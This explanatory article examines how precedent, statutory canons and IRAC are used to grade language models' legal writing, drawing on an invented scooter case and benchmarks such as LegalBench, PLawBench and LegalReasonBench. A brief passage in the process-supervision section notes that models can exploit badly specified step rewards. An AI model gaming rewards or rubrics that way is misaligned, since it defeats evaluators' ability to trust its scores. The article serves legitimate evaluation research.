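# Legal reasoning conventions as criteria for grading AI legal argument

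## What lawyers' conventions are and why they are used to grade AI

Conventions of legal reasoning are shared professional practices for what a legal argument should contain and how it should proceed. Three are central in the United States: courts follow earlier decisions in similar cases (precedent), judges read statutes using recognised maxims (canons), and law students learn to set out an analysis as issue, rule, application and conclusion (IRAC). Researchers and companies have recently begun to use these conventions to grade the legal writing of large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude.

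### Precedent, canons and IRAC

A precedent is an earlier decision that a court must follow or take into account in a later, similar case. The practice is most closely associated with the common law, the family of legal systems that began in England and includes the United States. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that a court must follow a binding precedent even if it believes the earlier judges got the law wrong. Precedent has this force because a lower court has no power to overrule a higher one. Only the holding, the ruling on the disputed point of law, is binding; remarks that the judges made in passing are not. It can be hard to tell how broad a holding is. In one famous case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable. That ruling could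 be read as covering drinks, consumable goods, or anything that can injure people if its maker is careless. A later court may also distinguish a precedent, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs in a legally important way. American students learn all this by reading appeal judgments, a teaching method that Christopher Columbus Langdell pioneered at Harvard.

Canons are maxims for reading statutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025) defines them as presumptions that judges make about statutory meaning. Some concern ordinary language. Under *noscitur a sociis* ("it is known by its associates"), for example, a judge reads a word in light of the words around it. Others favour a particular outcome. Under the rule of lenity, a judge resolves an ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Canons come from the courts, and some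 are much older than others. Lenity has roots in English common law, while the US Supreme Court first recognised the "major questions doctrine" by name in 2022. That doctrine requires clear statutory authority before an agency regulates on a matter of great economic and political significance. Canons bind judges less strictly than precedents do. The text or context of a statute can rebut a canon, two canons can point in opposite directions, and judges disagree about which canons are valid.

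IRAC is a layout for written legal analysis. The writer names the legal question, states the relevant law, applies it to the facts and gives the answer. Nobody is sure where IRAC came from. The earliest mention cited in Cooley Law School's *It's All About IRAC* dates from 1961, and Cooley also retells a story that credits the US Army, which suddenly had a mass of raw recruits to teach. Marquette University Law School's *Did you learn about IRAC in law school?* (2008) links its rise to the growth of a profession of legal writing teachers. Those teachers pass it on, and bar examiners look for it. In 2005 their magazine, *The Bar Examiner*, said that candidates must show mastery of its fundamentals. Practising lawyers are freer to depart from it. The Marquette article's author read some fifteen years of briefs from the Wisconsin Supreme Court and found that even the very best arguments often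 did not follow IRAC, at least in its rigid classroom version.

German law students learn the appraisal style (*Gutachtenstil*), which is related to IRAC. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) describe it in *BenGER*, a set of German exam cases for testing language models. It has four steps: ask whether a legal norm applies, define the norm's elements, test the facts against each element, and state the result. Lawyers call the third step subsumption, which means showing whether particular facts meet the elements of a legal rule.

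### The scooter case

An invented case makes the conventions easier to compare. A city ordinance bans any "car, motorcycle or other vehicle" from the city's parks. The city fines a courier for riding a slow electric scooter in a park. In an earlier case, an appeal court let off a motorised wheelchair user.

The case is a variant of "no vehicles in the park", a hypothetical law whose scope lawyers have debated for decades (Congressional Research Service, 2018). They have asked whether it covers bicycles, baby strollers, golf carts and drones.

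### Why graders turn to the conventions

If a language model writes an opinion on whether the courier must pay, there may be no answer key to grade it against, as there would be for arithmetic. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of legal grading, calls answers "open-text" when candidates apply the law to a set of facts in their own words, so that nobody could list every acceptable version. Acceptable answers may also differ in their conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for disputes in which the opposing arguments are legally equal, or in which nobody can rationally rank them, so that a decision either way would not be wrong. Nagl reports that under German examination law, an examiner must not mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong, although a weakly argued one may earn fewer points than a strong one.

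Even where a court has ruled, checking whether a model predicts the ruling reveals little about the quality of its argument. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and had it write an assessment and predict whether the court found a violation. On the 22 cases in the human evaluation, a program that always answered "violation" would have been right 77% of the time. GPT-5.4 also reached 77% under two sets of instructions and 82% under a third, a difference of one case. Three senior law students scored how fully each assessment carried out the four steps that such cases call for. The average scores ranged from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5, and the lowest was for the instructions that produced the highest accuracy. Twenty-two cases are far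 too few to establish how reasoning and accuracy relate in general, but they show that a grader who counts correct verdicts could give a respectable mark to a program that does no reasoning.

Graders therefore look at the argument, for which the legal profession already has written standards. They usually apply these standards through a rubric, a list of criteria that each carry points or levels. *LegalBench*, a 2023 collection of mostly short legal tasks, borrowed categories from IRAC. For longer answers, according to Nagl, benchmarks and teaching tools have since 2025 converged on a design in which an expert writes a rubric for each task and an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers, applies it. *Magis-Bench* (2026), which tests models on magistrate-level tasks, uses the official exam rubrics unchanged and has four models score each answer from 0 to 10.

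*LexRubric* (2026) splits grading into narrow criteria, and its judge decides only whether the answer meets each one. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the total positive points available. Human graders often disagree about the same legal essay, so it helps that anyone who doubts a mark can look up the criterion and dispute it.

### Reasoning that experts approve and reasoning that is correct

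Process-based supervision is AI researchers' term for judging or rewarding a system for its reasoning steps instead of only for its final answer. The standard example is from mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) had people label the steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, which is a model that scores answers, and compared it with one trained only on whether final answers were right. Each reward model then picked from 100 attempts at each of a set of new science and mathematics exam questions. The one trained on step labels picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the other.

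Lightman and colleagues also saw a safety advantage, because the method encourages models to follow "a process endorsed by humans". Later papers are less favourable. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) points to methods that do well with little or no human labelling of steps, and suggests that the statistical benefit may be less fundamental than researchers had thought. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models can more easily exploit step rewards that are badly specified.

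*Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) adds a reward for identifying the right sentencing factors. The paper's rationale is that rewarding only the predicted sentence teaches a model little when the prediction is right but the reasoning is wrong.

But the method does not carry over fully from mathematics to law. Lightman's team could test whether the steps that people endorsed led to right answers, because the answers could be checked independently. A grader of legal argument often has only the endorsement. Two lawyers on opposite sides of the scooter case could each write an opinion that any examiner would pass, even though the courier either has to pay or does not. So experts can approve an opinion that is wrong, at least in cases with one right outcome.

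Acceptance by the profession is harder to separate from correctness in law than in algebra. Under the doctrine of precedent, a court's ruling becomes part of the law because the court made it, even if the court erred. The profession's view is therefore more than a guess at some fact that exists apart from the profession. Still, a rubric mark shows only what the people who wrote the rubric accept, and a claim that the conclusion is right needs further support.

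### Legal method as a guide for AI

Some researchers want to use these conventions for more than grading. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys three ways law could help with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values and interests. AI systems could comply with legal rules, they could use methods of legal interpretation in their reasoning, and their designers could borrow legal structures such as an agent's duties to a principal.

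The interpretive proposal concerns canons and precedents. Developers already steer models with written principles, but a principle such as "uphold fairness" leaves much open. Kolt and colleagues suggest that canons could settle which sources a system may consult and how it reasons about them, and that a store of earlier decisions could guide new ones. They would also have AI systems give legally valid justifications for their decisions, so that people could oversee systems too complex to follow directly. This is a research agenda, and in their view AI systems cannot yet make the complex normative judgements that reasoning from past cases requires. They also separate legal capability, which is how well a system performs legal tasks, from legal alignment, which includes how it interprets the rules in its own specifications. Most existing tests measure capability, but a model might write an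 excellent opinion about the scooter and still use nothing like legal method when it applies its developer's principles.

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025), Caputo, a lead author of that survey, compares legal theories with AI training methods. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that judges should settle hard cases by general moral principles while still fitting past decisions. Caputo pairs this view with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which one model ranks pairs of answers against a written list of principles and the rankings are used to train another model. Caputo also pairs Cass Sunstein's account of law as reasoning by analogy with case-based alignment, in which expert judgements on example cases guide the model.

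The comparison is meant to show that rules and examples depend on each other. The word "vehicle" in a park ban gets its meaning from cases, and the cases are of little use until someone has worked out which of their features matter. Yet Caputo grants that neither Dworkin nor Sunstein avoids a familiar problem: nobody can observe how human judges think, and the reasons they publish may be rationalisations.

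### Layout, method of justification and decision process

A judge can rationalise a decision after the fact only because the argument for a conclusion is distinct from how the judge reached it. We have to separate three things that a convention might govern before asking what a grade based on convention measures.

The layout of an argument is the parts that appear on the page and their order. Some scoring rules check only this layout. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal practice tasks, awards certain points only if the reasoning follows a set sequence. *JPO* (2026), a method for training models to predict criminal judgments, rewards an answer for including each of four expected stages and for the length of each stage, up to a cap. An answer can earn this reward and still be legally incoherent, so *JPO* adds a separate reward for consistency between neighbouring stages.

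The method of justification is the set of rules on which reasons count in law and how they may support a conclusion. These rules determine, for example, whether an opinion on the scooter may leave out the wheelchair decision, and whether the courier's need to earn a living counts as a legal reason. Rearranging headings doesn't answer such questions. Layout can also change without changing the justification. For example, Nagl and colleagues note that German students put the result last, whereas German courts write in a judgment style that puts it first.

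The decision process is how a judge, lawyer or model actually reached the conclusion, which may differ from the reasoning in the written argument. A student may decide at once that the fine stands and then fill in the four parts of IRAC to match. Graham (2015), in *Why-Rac?*, cites a legal rhetoric textbook which observes that it is often easiest to begin with the conclusion and work backwards, and adds that teachers try to break this habit.

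A model's reasoning is at least as hard to see. Raina and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 used an average of about 1,700 to 3,600 tokens (the chunks of text a model works in) on internal reasoning that OpenAI does not disclose. The summaries OpenAI can return instead were empty in up to half of the cases, depending on the instructions. The team scored only the written assessment and compared the hidden reasoning to a student's notes or a court's private deliberations.

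Writers have described IRAC in each of these ways. Graham quotes a website for law students that calls it "the process by which all lawyers think about any legal problem". Graham would keep it as a basic framework for analysis but drop it as a template for writing. Beazley (1995), in *Fire, Flood, Famine & IRAC?*, defends it mainly as a way to give readers the necessary elements in a useful order.

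Formalists and realists, two long-standing camps in legal theory, have argued over related claims about human judges. For AI, suppose a model's opinion about the scooter earns full marks under a rubric that experts built from these conventions. Has the grader learned that the opinion has the expected parts, that its reasons are ones the law accepts, or that the model reached its conclusion because of those reasons?

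## Turning issue, rule, application and conclusion into a scoring scheme

A grader can use IRAC to check the issue, rule, application and conclusion of a legal answer separately. Each part needs a different kind of check. Application contains most of the argument and is the hardest to check.

### What a grader can check

The scooter case raises two issues: whether a slow electric scooter is an "other vehicle", and whether the ruling in favour of the wheelchair user also protects the courier. A grader can list these in advance and tick off each one an answer raises. The question "Does the courier have to pay?" should earn no marks, because it only repeats what the client wants to know. The weakness of a tick list is that an answer can raise twenty questions and still get full marks because the right two are among them.

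A grader can look up the rule and check that it exists, is in force, applies in this city and matches the writer's account of it. *PLawBench* reviewed low-scoring answers on Chinese law and found that some models cited repealed statutes, left out the main statute, or gave the right article number with the wrong content.

The application depends on the facts of the case, so the grader can't look it up in a reference work. The grader has to decide beforehand which inferences a good answer needs, for example that the scooter, like a car or a motorcycle, has a motor and carries a person. The grader must then recognise each inference however it is worded, and distinguish it from a sentence that merely states the rule and the facts together.

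The conclusion is easy to find, and a grader can check that it follows from the application. But the grader can fairly mark it right or wrong only when the law gives a definite answer, which it does not in the scooter case.

### Three answers to the scooter case

A bare answer restates the law and gives a result:

> The question is whether the courier broke the park ordinance. The ordinance bans any car, motorcycle or other vehicle from the city's parks. The courier rode an electric scooter in a park. The courier therefore broke the ordinance and must pay the fine.

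A reasoned answer connects the facts to the law:

> Is a slow electric scooter an "other vehicle", and if so, does the wheelchair ruling protect the courier? The ordinance bans any car, motorcycle or other vehicle, but an appeal court has excused the user of a motorised wheelchair. Like a car or a motorcycle, the scooter has a motor and carries a person. It can hurt pedestrians even at low speed, so it is a vehicle. The courier can leave the scooter at the gate and walk in, but a wheelchair user generally cannot do the same with the wheelchair. The ruling therefore does not help the courier, who must pay.

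A wrong-rule answer has a perfect layout but misreports the ordinance:

> Issue: Does the ordinance ban electric scooters?
> Rule: The ordinance bans cars, motorcycles and other fast vehicles.
> Application: The courier's scooter is slow. A slow machine is not a fast vehicle, so the scooter falls outside the ban.
> Conclusion: The courier does not have to pay.

All of the arguments contain an issue, a rule, some kind of application and a conclusion, in the expected order. A grader who checked only the layout would pass them all, and might well prefer the one with headings.

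*LEGALBENCH* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) used two measures that separate such answers. An explanation counts as correct if it doesn't misstate the rule or the facts, assert the wrong outcome, or make errors of logic or arithmetic. It counts as containing analysis if it draws inferences from the facts that matter under the rule and shows how they lead to the conclusion. Since either outcome is defensible in the scooter case, a grader has to drop the check for a wrong outcome and use the other four checks for correctness.

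| Answer | Four parts in order | Free of error | Contains analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasoned | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong-rule | Yes | No | Only under its own rule |

The bare answer meets the correctness criterion because it omits the steps where it could have made an error. It gives no argument that a scooter is a vehicle and does not address the wheelchair ruling. The wrong-rule answer draws a valid inference, but from a word ("fast") that is not in the ordinance.

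### LegalBench and the single step

Guha and colleagues devised these measures for a small part of a large collection. In 2022 they asked lawyers and legal scholars to contribute tasks, and by August 2023 they had 162 tasks from 36 sources. They sorted the tasks into six categories. Four come from IRAC: spotting issues, recalling rules, applying rules and reaching conclusions. The other two are interpreting legal texts and understanding legal rhetoric, which includes recognising when a judge relies on textualist tools.

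Each task tests one step alone. In an issue task, the model reads a post from a legal advice forum and decides whether it raises a question about welfare benefits. In a recall task, the model lists the four requirements for certifying a class action in US federal courts. In a conclusion task, the prompt supplies the rule. For example, given that the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of US commercial laws, governs sales of goods and that Alice is selling Bob her bike, the model must name the law that governs their contract.

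Application tasks use the same questions as conclusion tasks but ask for an explanation. In the bike example, an explanation that cites the Code and gives the right result is correct but contains no analysis. Adding that a bike is a good is enough to earn the mark for analysis.

On a law exam, by contrast, students have to build each step on the one before. Guha and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They also acknowledge that they included only questions with a definite answer, which would have excluded the scooter case.

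GPT-4, the strongest of the 20 models tested, scored 89.9% on conclusions and 59.2% on recalling rules. For application, a legally trained person checked the explanations against a guide that listed the necessary inferences. This takes time, and only three models were graded this way. GPT-4's explanations were correct 82.2% of the time and contained analysis 79.7% of the time. GPT-3.5's were correct only 58.5% of the time and contained analysis 44.2% of the time, although it scored 78.0% on conclusions. The comparison is rough, because the grader read only a sample of the answers for some tasks, but it suggests that GPT-3.5 often gave the right answer without being able to explain it.

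Sometimes GPT-3.5's explanation was plainly wrong. One task asked whether a federal court could hear a $34,000 claim by a woman from Nebraska against a woman from Washington. To hear this type of case, the court needs the two sides to come from different states and the claim to exceed $75,000. GPT-3.5 correctly answered no because the claim was too small, so a grader who looked only at the outcome would have given it full marks. But it added that the parties failed the first condition because they were "both from different states", which is what the condition requires.

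In its report on *LegalReasonBench*, a newer and harder test, micro1 writes that frontier models have saturated LegalBench's format, meaning that the best models score so highly that the test no longer distinguishes between them. micro1 is promoting its own test and so has a reason to call an older one saturated, but the claim is plausible for short questions with definite answers.

LegalBench results are limited evidence of legal reasoning. Models can perform a step when someone else has isolated it. Nearly three quarters of the tasks are interpretation tasks, mostly short questions about contracts and policies, so a model could have a high average and still apply rules poorly. Comparing a model's label with the expected label also doesn't assess its explanation.

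### Separating subsumption from form in German exams

The German appraisal style requires students to write out each step, so graders can mark a whole answer and still distinguish the steps within it. Nagl and colleagues based a 100-point scheme on this style for 596 exam-style cases. An LLM judge compares each solution with an expert's reference solution on ten dimensions.

| Dimension | Points | What earns full marks |
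|---|---|---|
| Result | 20 | Main results match the reference or are equally defensible |
| Doctrinal knowledge | 15 | Accurate definitions and norms, and a reasoned choice between competing legal views |
| Subsumption | 15 | Consistent use of the facts, clear arguments, structured balancing |
| Issue identification | 10 | No major problem missed |
| Legal grounding | 10 | The right claims or tests, in a logical sequence |
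| Problem depth | 10 | Long on difficult points, short on easy ones |
| Methodological style | 10 | Question, definition, subsumption and result visible at each important point |
| Organisation | 5 | Clear headings and levels |
| Terminology | 3 | Precise legal language |
| Formalities | 2 | Proper citations and careful handling of the facts |

Two general instructions to the judge matter as much as the weights. The first is to give no points for legal buzzwords without a definition or subsumption, which would lower the bare scooter answer's score. The second is a German grading principle that graders should not punish the same mistake twice. If an early mistake affects later parts of a solution, the judge should assess those parts as if the earlier result had been right, provided the method is sound.

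Under this approach, the wrong-rule scooter answer would lose marks for doctrinal knowledge and legal grounding but could keep some for subsumption, because it applies its false rule to the facts. Under LegalBench's correctness measure, the same mistake makes the whole explanation incorrect. Neither treatment is obviously right. Separate marks show a teacher which skills a student has, but a client who receives the opinion will act on a rule that does not exist.

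In May 2026, Nagl and colleagues tested 12 models. They report each model's total score and its score on a reasoning core of seven dimensions, which excludes organisation, terminology and formalities. The difference between the two gives the marks for those three dimensions of form. On 15 newly written cases, every model earned about 7.5 to 8.5 of the 10 points for form, while scores on the reasoning core ranged from 33 out of 100 for Llama 4 to 68 for Claude Opus 4.7. The 581 cases from a German law students' journal show the same pattern.

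Nearly all the models had learned to make an answer look like a German exam solution, and the weakest did it almost as well as the strongest. Removing the marks for form leaves the models' ranking unchanged. However, the scheme doesn't fully separate form from reasoning. Nagl and colleagues count the 10 points for methodological style as part of the reasoning core, but a grader can award many of them for visible steps, whatever the legal quality of those steps.

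Their error analysis found real solutions that resembled the wrong-rule answer, methodically well formed but argued from the wrong legal norms. On the journal cases, these made up 11% of the solutions by open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) and 3.3% of those by the leading closed models. But in about a fifth of their solutions, the leading models wrote at length and earned no more than half marks for subsumption and problem depth.

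Sound subsumption and a correct outcome nearly always went together. Of 6,959 solutions to the journal cases, only 18 combined a correct outcome with weak subsumption, and 16 combined a wrong outcome with sound subsumption. Graders may therefore gain little by scoring the two separately. The overlap may also reflect how the solutions were scored, because the same judge scored both with access to the reference solution and may have rated the subsumption higher when the outcome matched.

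### When the order of the reasons counts

Graders also have to decide whether to give points for reasons wherever they appear in an answer. *PLawBench*, which has 750 case-analysis questions on Chinese law, handles this differently for two types of question.

Some legal tests are checklists. In one question, a customer sues a repair shop that has kept a phone, and the model has to say whether the lawsuit meets the conditions for filing. The law lists four: the plaintiff has a direct interest, there is an identifiable defendant, the claims are specific and supported, and the court may hear the case. The model can earn 10 points for each, in any order, because none depends on another.

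Other questions have a fixed sequence of steps. In a copyright dispute over images that someone generated with AI prompts, the model must first determine whether copyright protects the images. It makes sense to consider whether the defendants copied them only after that. Each step is worth 10 points, but a model that takes them out of order gets no points for either.

Some steps in a legal justification depend on others. For example, there can be no infringement without a protected work. But a writer need not present the steps in that order. In the scooter case, the wheelchair ruling matters only if the scooter is a vehicle. A lawyer could still open with the ruling, say that it matters only if the scooter is a vehicle, and then show that it is. The reasons and the logic connecting them would be the same, yet a strict sequence rule would award zero. *PLawBench* therefore uses order as a sign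 that the writer understands the dependence, which will usually work but can wrongly penalize a good writer.

Every model did worse on the questions with a fixed sequence. The strongest lost more than 6 to 8 points on reasoning, while GPT-4o, which already scored poorly, lost almost none. The sequence rule may not be the only cause, since these questions also tend to involve more complicated cases.

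*PLawBench* also awards points separately for facts, conclusion, reasoning and statutes. It tested 24 models, mostly from 2025, and the best scores were 92% for facts, 72% for conclusions, 65% for reasoning and 54% for statutes. All 24 scored higher on conclusions than on reasoning. Naming the law was the weakest area, as it had been for GPT-4 in 2023.

### LegalReasonBench and the whole legal matter

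micro1 built LegalReasonBench, ran the models and published the results itself. It also recommends tasks of this kind for training models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that current models fall short. Still, the test comes closer to legal practice than an exam does, and the company describes its scoring in detail.

Practising lawyers wrote 50 matters, each with a file of pleadings, court orders, exhibits and similar documents. Each matter has two to five assignments, for a total of 122. The assignments arrive one after another and often bring new facts or filings. About three quarters call for a legal memorandum, and most of the rest call for a document to file in court. In 28 matters, the file contains the governing law and the model may not look elsewhere, while in the other 22 it has to research the law online.

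The lawyers also wrote 2,236 grading criteria. Of these, 1,883 add points for something the answer should contain and 353 subtract points for mistakes such as misreporting the file. Three LLM judges vote on whether an answer meets each criterion. A separate panel of three models labelled every criterion as issue, rule, application, conclusion or other. Application accounts for 57% of the positive points, rule for 23%, conclusion for 14% and issue for 5%.

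The score for an assignment is

(points earned − penalty points) ÷ positive points available,

and it cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1. micro1 then combines the assignments in each matter, weighted by points, averages three runs of the matter, and averages over all 50.

Suppose a grader scores the scooter answers with similar weights, giving up to 5 points for the issue, 25 for the rule, 55 for the application and 15 for the conclusion, and deducting 30 for an invented rule. The reasoned answer could earn all 100 points. The bare answer would get 40, for the rule and the conclusion. The wrong-rule answer would get at most 20, for the issue and a defensible conclusion, and the penalty would reduce that to 0. With the penalty, an answer that looks perfect but invents its rule scores nothing. But an answer with no application still scores 40%, so the breakdown by component matters.

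micro1's results for eight models are below. The component columns leave out penalties, whereas the overall column includes them.

| Model | Overall | Issue | Rule | Application | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50.8% | 74.2% | 56.6% | 57.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 50.6% | 67.6% | 55.9% | 55.4% | 56.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.5% | 67.0% | 52.1% | 51.4% | 54.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 40.4% | 63.6% | 51.1% | 44.4% | 42.9% |
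| Grok 4.7 | 40.4% | 49.7% | 47.2% | 43.0% | 46.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39.6% | 63.2% | 44.0% | 44.8% | 48.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.5% | 64.9% | 45.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 31.9% | 51.6% | 35.4% | 31.3% | 32.8% |

Every model was better at spotting issues than at stating or applying the law. The gap between issue and application is statistically clear for six of the eight models, and the gap between issue and rule is clear for four. The issue scores are less certain than the others because they are based on fewer criteria. Seven of the eight models also did better on conclusions than on application. This difference is in the same direction as in *PLawBench*, but here it is only 1 to 3 points.

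No model met every criterion of any matter in any run, and models completed only 9% of individual assignments without missing a criterion. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 are effectively tied. Argon was tested later than the others, after the lawyers had updated 17 matters. On the unchanged matters, it led by less than a point.

micro1 has since evaluated Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and five other newer models, but its written analysis covers only the original eight.

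#### Finding the law

In matters where the model had to find the law itself, scores for stating the rule were 26 to 38 percentage points lower than in matters where the file supplied it, and scores for application were 11 to 25 points lower. Claude Fable 5.1 stated the governing rule correctly about four times in five when the file supplied it and about two times in five when it did not. Some of the gap may come from other differences between the two groups of matters, which involve different facts and areas of law.

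An audit of 64 failures in the research matters supports the view that research is the main problem. In most of these failures, the model never found the governing authority. In about a fifth, it found the authority and stated it correctly, then misapplied it. More searching did not help. Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 17 lookups per run on research matters and GPT-6 Astra averaged more than 100, but their overall scores were within a point of each other.

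When a model has to perform all the steps, a mistake in the rule can carry over into the application. LegalBench avoided this problem by supplying the rule. In a real matter, a lawyer who has the wrong rule will usually go on to apply it. A model that does the same will lose marks for both steps unless the rubric gives credit for applying the wrong rule correctly.

Models do not always use the material they are given. micro1 also audited 60 failures on criteria that depended on particular exhibits or scanned documents. In 48 of them, the model had received the content but usually failed to draw the legal inference. For example, it might describe a photograph accurately but never explain what the photograph proved.

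#### Penalties and the wrong standard

Penalties reveal mistakes that the positive criteria miss. Argon, Fable and Opus each triggered about a quarter of the possible penalties, compared with an eighth for GPT-6 Astra. micro1 concludes that the leading models include more correct material but don't reliably leave out errors.

Its own figures suggest a narrower conclusion, that high scorers are neither more nor less prone to errors than weaker models. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 11 points below Argon overall but incurred penalties for rules, application and conclusions about as often. Muse Spark 1.3 was similar. Penalty rates differ mainly between the two GPT-6 models and most of the rest.

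One matter was an appeal from a gang trial in which the judge had refused to instruct the jury on justification, a defence that would excuse otherwise criminal conduct. The model had to analyse that refusal. Appeal courts review some decisions for abuse of discretion, deferring to the trial judge unless the decision was unreasonable, and review others *de novo*, deciding the question afresh. The file contained all the relevant case law, which required *de novo* review of the refusal. Models instead applied abuse of discretion, which lawyers often associate with jury instructions, and lost 30 points.

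This is a subtler mistake than inventing a rule. Abuse of discretion is a real legal standard, and an answer built on it could have a sound layout, accurate citations and consistent reasoning. To catch the mistake, a grader would need to know which standard governed this ruling. The rubric penalized it because a lawyer had foreseen it and written it in, and a model that made an unforeseen mistake of the same kind might lose no points.

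#### Length

A rubric that mostly adds points for content encourages long answers. Argon wrote a median of about 10,600 words per assignment and Fable about 9,700, compared with 2,700 for the lowest scorer, GPT-6 Sol. To separate length from ability, micro1 compared answers by the same model to the same assignment. Doubling the length added about 3 points on average, almost entirely because longer answers met more criteria. The gain was 18 points for Argon and 9 for Fable, but Opus and GPT-6 Astra lost slightly because their longer answers triggered more penalties.

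Length therefore does not explain the whole ranking, but Argon's result is hard to interpret. Its longer drafts may contain more good analysis, or they may meet more criteria by covering more ground, and we cannot tell which from the score alone. The German scheme, by contrast, gives points for being brief on easy matters.

micro1 told the models about the word limits that two New York federal courts place on briefs, but did not enforce them or deduct points for exceeding them. Fable stayed within the limit in 56% of its briefs, while three models always did. When micro1 removed the instruction about limits, the filings grew by 19% and scores changed by less than a point.

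#### From one assignment to the next

micro1 expected a model that began a matter well to continue well, as it believes good lawyers do. A model's score on the first assignment turned out to predict almost nothing about its later ones. Forgetting was rarely to blame. In an audit of 48 failures on later assignments, only one came from lost context, and about a dozen repeated a gap in the first piece of work. Most arose from the new material. A good IRAC analysis of one question is apparently weak evidence about how the same model will handle the next.

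### Does IRAC fit the harder parts of legal reasoning?

IRAC best describes the application of a settled rule to clear facts. In the scooter case, most of the work is deciding what "other vehicle" means, comparing the courier with the wheelchair user, and perhaps weighing the safety of people on foot against the usefulness of a slow scooter. Critics object that IRAC has no separate place for these tasks, so writers and graders can overlook them. *PLawBench* argues that IRAC-style evaluations mainly capture surface structure. Guha and colleagues, who are friendlier to IRAC, still put interpretation and rhetoric in categories of their own because these skills do not always fit it.

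The wrong-rule answer misstates the ordinance by using the word "fast." But if the candidate had argued that cars and motorcycles are dangerous because they are fast, and that "other vehicle" should therefore cover only fast machines, the same word would be part of a respectable interpretation. A grader who only checks the rule against the text of the ordinance will mark both versions wrong. A grader who accepts interpretations has to judge the candidate's argument at a step that was supposed to be a simple check.

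Classifying the criteria in LegalReasonBench also required judgment. The three models on micro1's panel all agreed on 78% of the labels and split two to one on 20%. In 39 cases each model chose a different label, and the company's legal research lead decided. That is fairly good agreement, but the boundaries between the components leave room for dispute, and the scores by component depend on where those boundaries are drawn.

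Legal-writing teachers reply that the critics are attacking a rigid version of IRAC. A writer can treat the meaning of "other vehicle" as a separate issue and analyse it fully before turning to the scooter. IRAC also allows for analogy, since lawyers compare earlier cases when they apply a rule. This reply is compatible with Beazley's defence of IRAC as a useful order for readers, and with Graham's wish to keep it for analysis but drop it as a template.

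Teachers have also changed the formula. In CREAC, the writer gives the conclusion, the rule, an explanation of the rule, the application and the conclusion again. The explanation shows how courts have understood the rule in earlier cases. For the scooter, the writer would explain why the appeal court let off the wheelchair user before saying anything about the courier. CRuPAC is similar but calls the explanation "rule proof", because the writer has to show from authority that the rule is as stated. Either variant would have exposed the invented rule about fast vehicles, because the candidate would have had no authority to cite for it.

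This answers the objection fairly well for writing. It helps less with grading, because a scheme can include a place for analogy without a standard for judging whether the analogy is good. LegalReasonBench groups testing legal elements, comparing cases and weighing interests under application, so we can't tell from Fable's 55% on that component which of these it does badly. The individual criteria may well show which, since lawyers wrote them for each matter, but that detail is lost once micro1 adds up the results by IRAC component.

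The German scheme preserves more of it. Its criteria include a reasoned choice between competing legal views (under doctrinal knowledge), structured balancing (under subsumption) and a sense of priorities (under problem depth). These are closer to what the critics find missing, and harder to reduce to a yes or no. Two graders could agree that the reasoned scooter answer compares the courier with the wheelchair user, but disagree about whether the courier's ability to walk should matter in law.

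## Precedent as a test of AI argument

An appeal court has already let off the user of a motorised wheelchair, so both sides in the scooter case have to address its ruling. A grader can use a database to check some of the steps involved, but others depend on which facts matter in law.

### The steps of an argument from precedent

A cited case has to exist, but a language model may cite one that doesn't. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) tests whether 21 models can recover or verify citations to US cases, or respond that they cannot.

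The lawyer then has to find the holding, which is the court's ruling on the disputed point of law. In its judgment, the court typically also recites the facts, identifies the disputed point, gives reasons and announces who wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that judges very rarely state the holding explicitly, and that even when a judge does, later courts need not treat the exact words as binding. The lawyer therefore reconstructs it from the whole judgment. The appeal court might have held that slow machines are not vehicles, or that the ban does not cover machines people need for medical reasons. A grader can reject a holding that contradicts the judgment but may have to accept more than one that fits it.

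Most judgments contain no new ruling on the law, because the parties disagreed only about what happened. If the wheelchair user had won because nobody could prove that the wheelchair was in the park, the case would not help the courier.

Next, the lawyer asks whether the holding binds the court that will hear the new case. Most appeal courts must follow their own earlier decisions as well as those of higher courts, although they can sometimes overrule their own. Courts generally need not follow lower courts. A grader can check whether a holding is binding against a chart of the court system, but this is harder when two precedents conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) handles such conflicts formally, using the dates of the decisions and the ranks of the courts.

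The lawyer must also check that the precedent is still good law, meaning that no later court has overruled it or seriously weakened it.

If the precedent passes all these checks, the court must follow it or distinguish it, unless it has the power to overrule it. Overruling usually requires more than disagreement with the earlier decision, which may have to be "clearly" or "plainly" wrong. The Encyclopedia gives two formal limits on distinguishing. The new ruling must keep the conditions of the old one and add to them, and it must still support the result of the earlier case.

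Suppose the appeal court held that slow machines are not vehicles, in a case where the wheelchair user was on an empty path. A trial court could rule that a slow machine is not a vehicle unless its user takes it along a crowded path. It could not rule that a slow machine is a vehicle whenever it has a motor, because the wheelchair user would have lost under that rule.

These limits are easy to apply but weak. A ruling that a slow machine is not a vehicle "unless it is red" satisfies both if the wheelchair was grey. To reject it, a grader needs an account of which differences matter.

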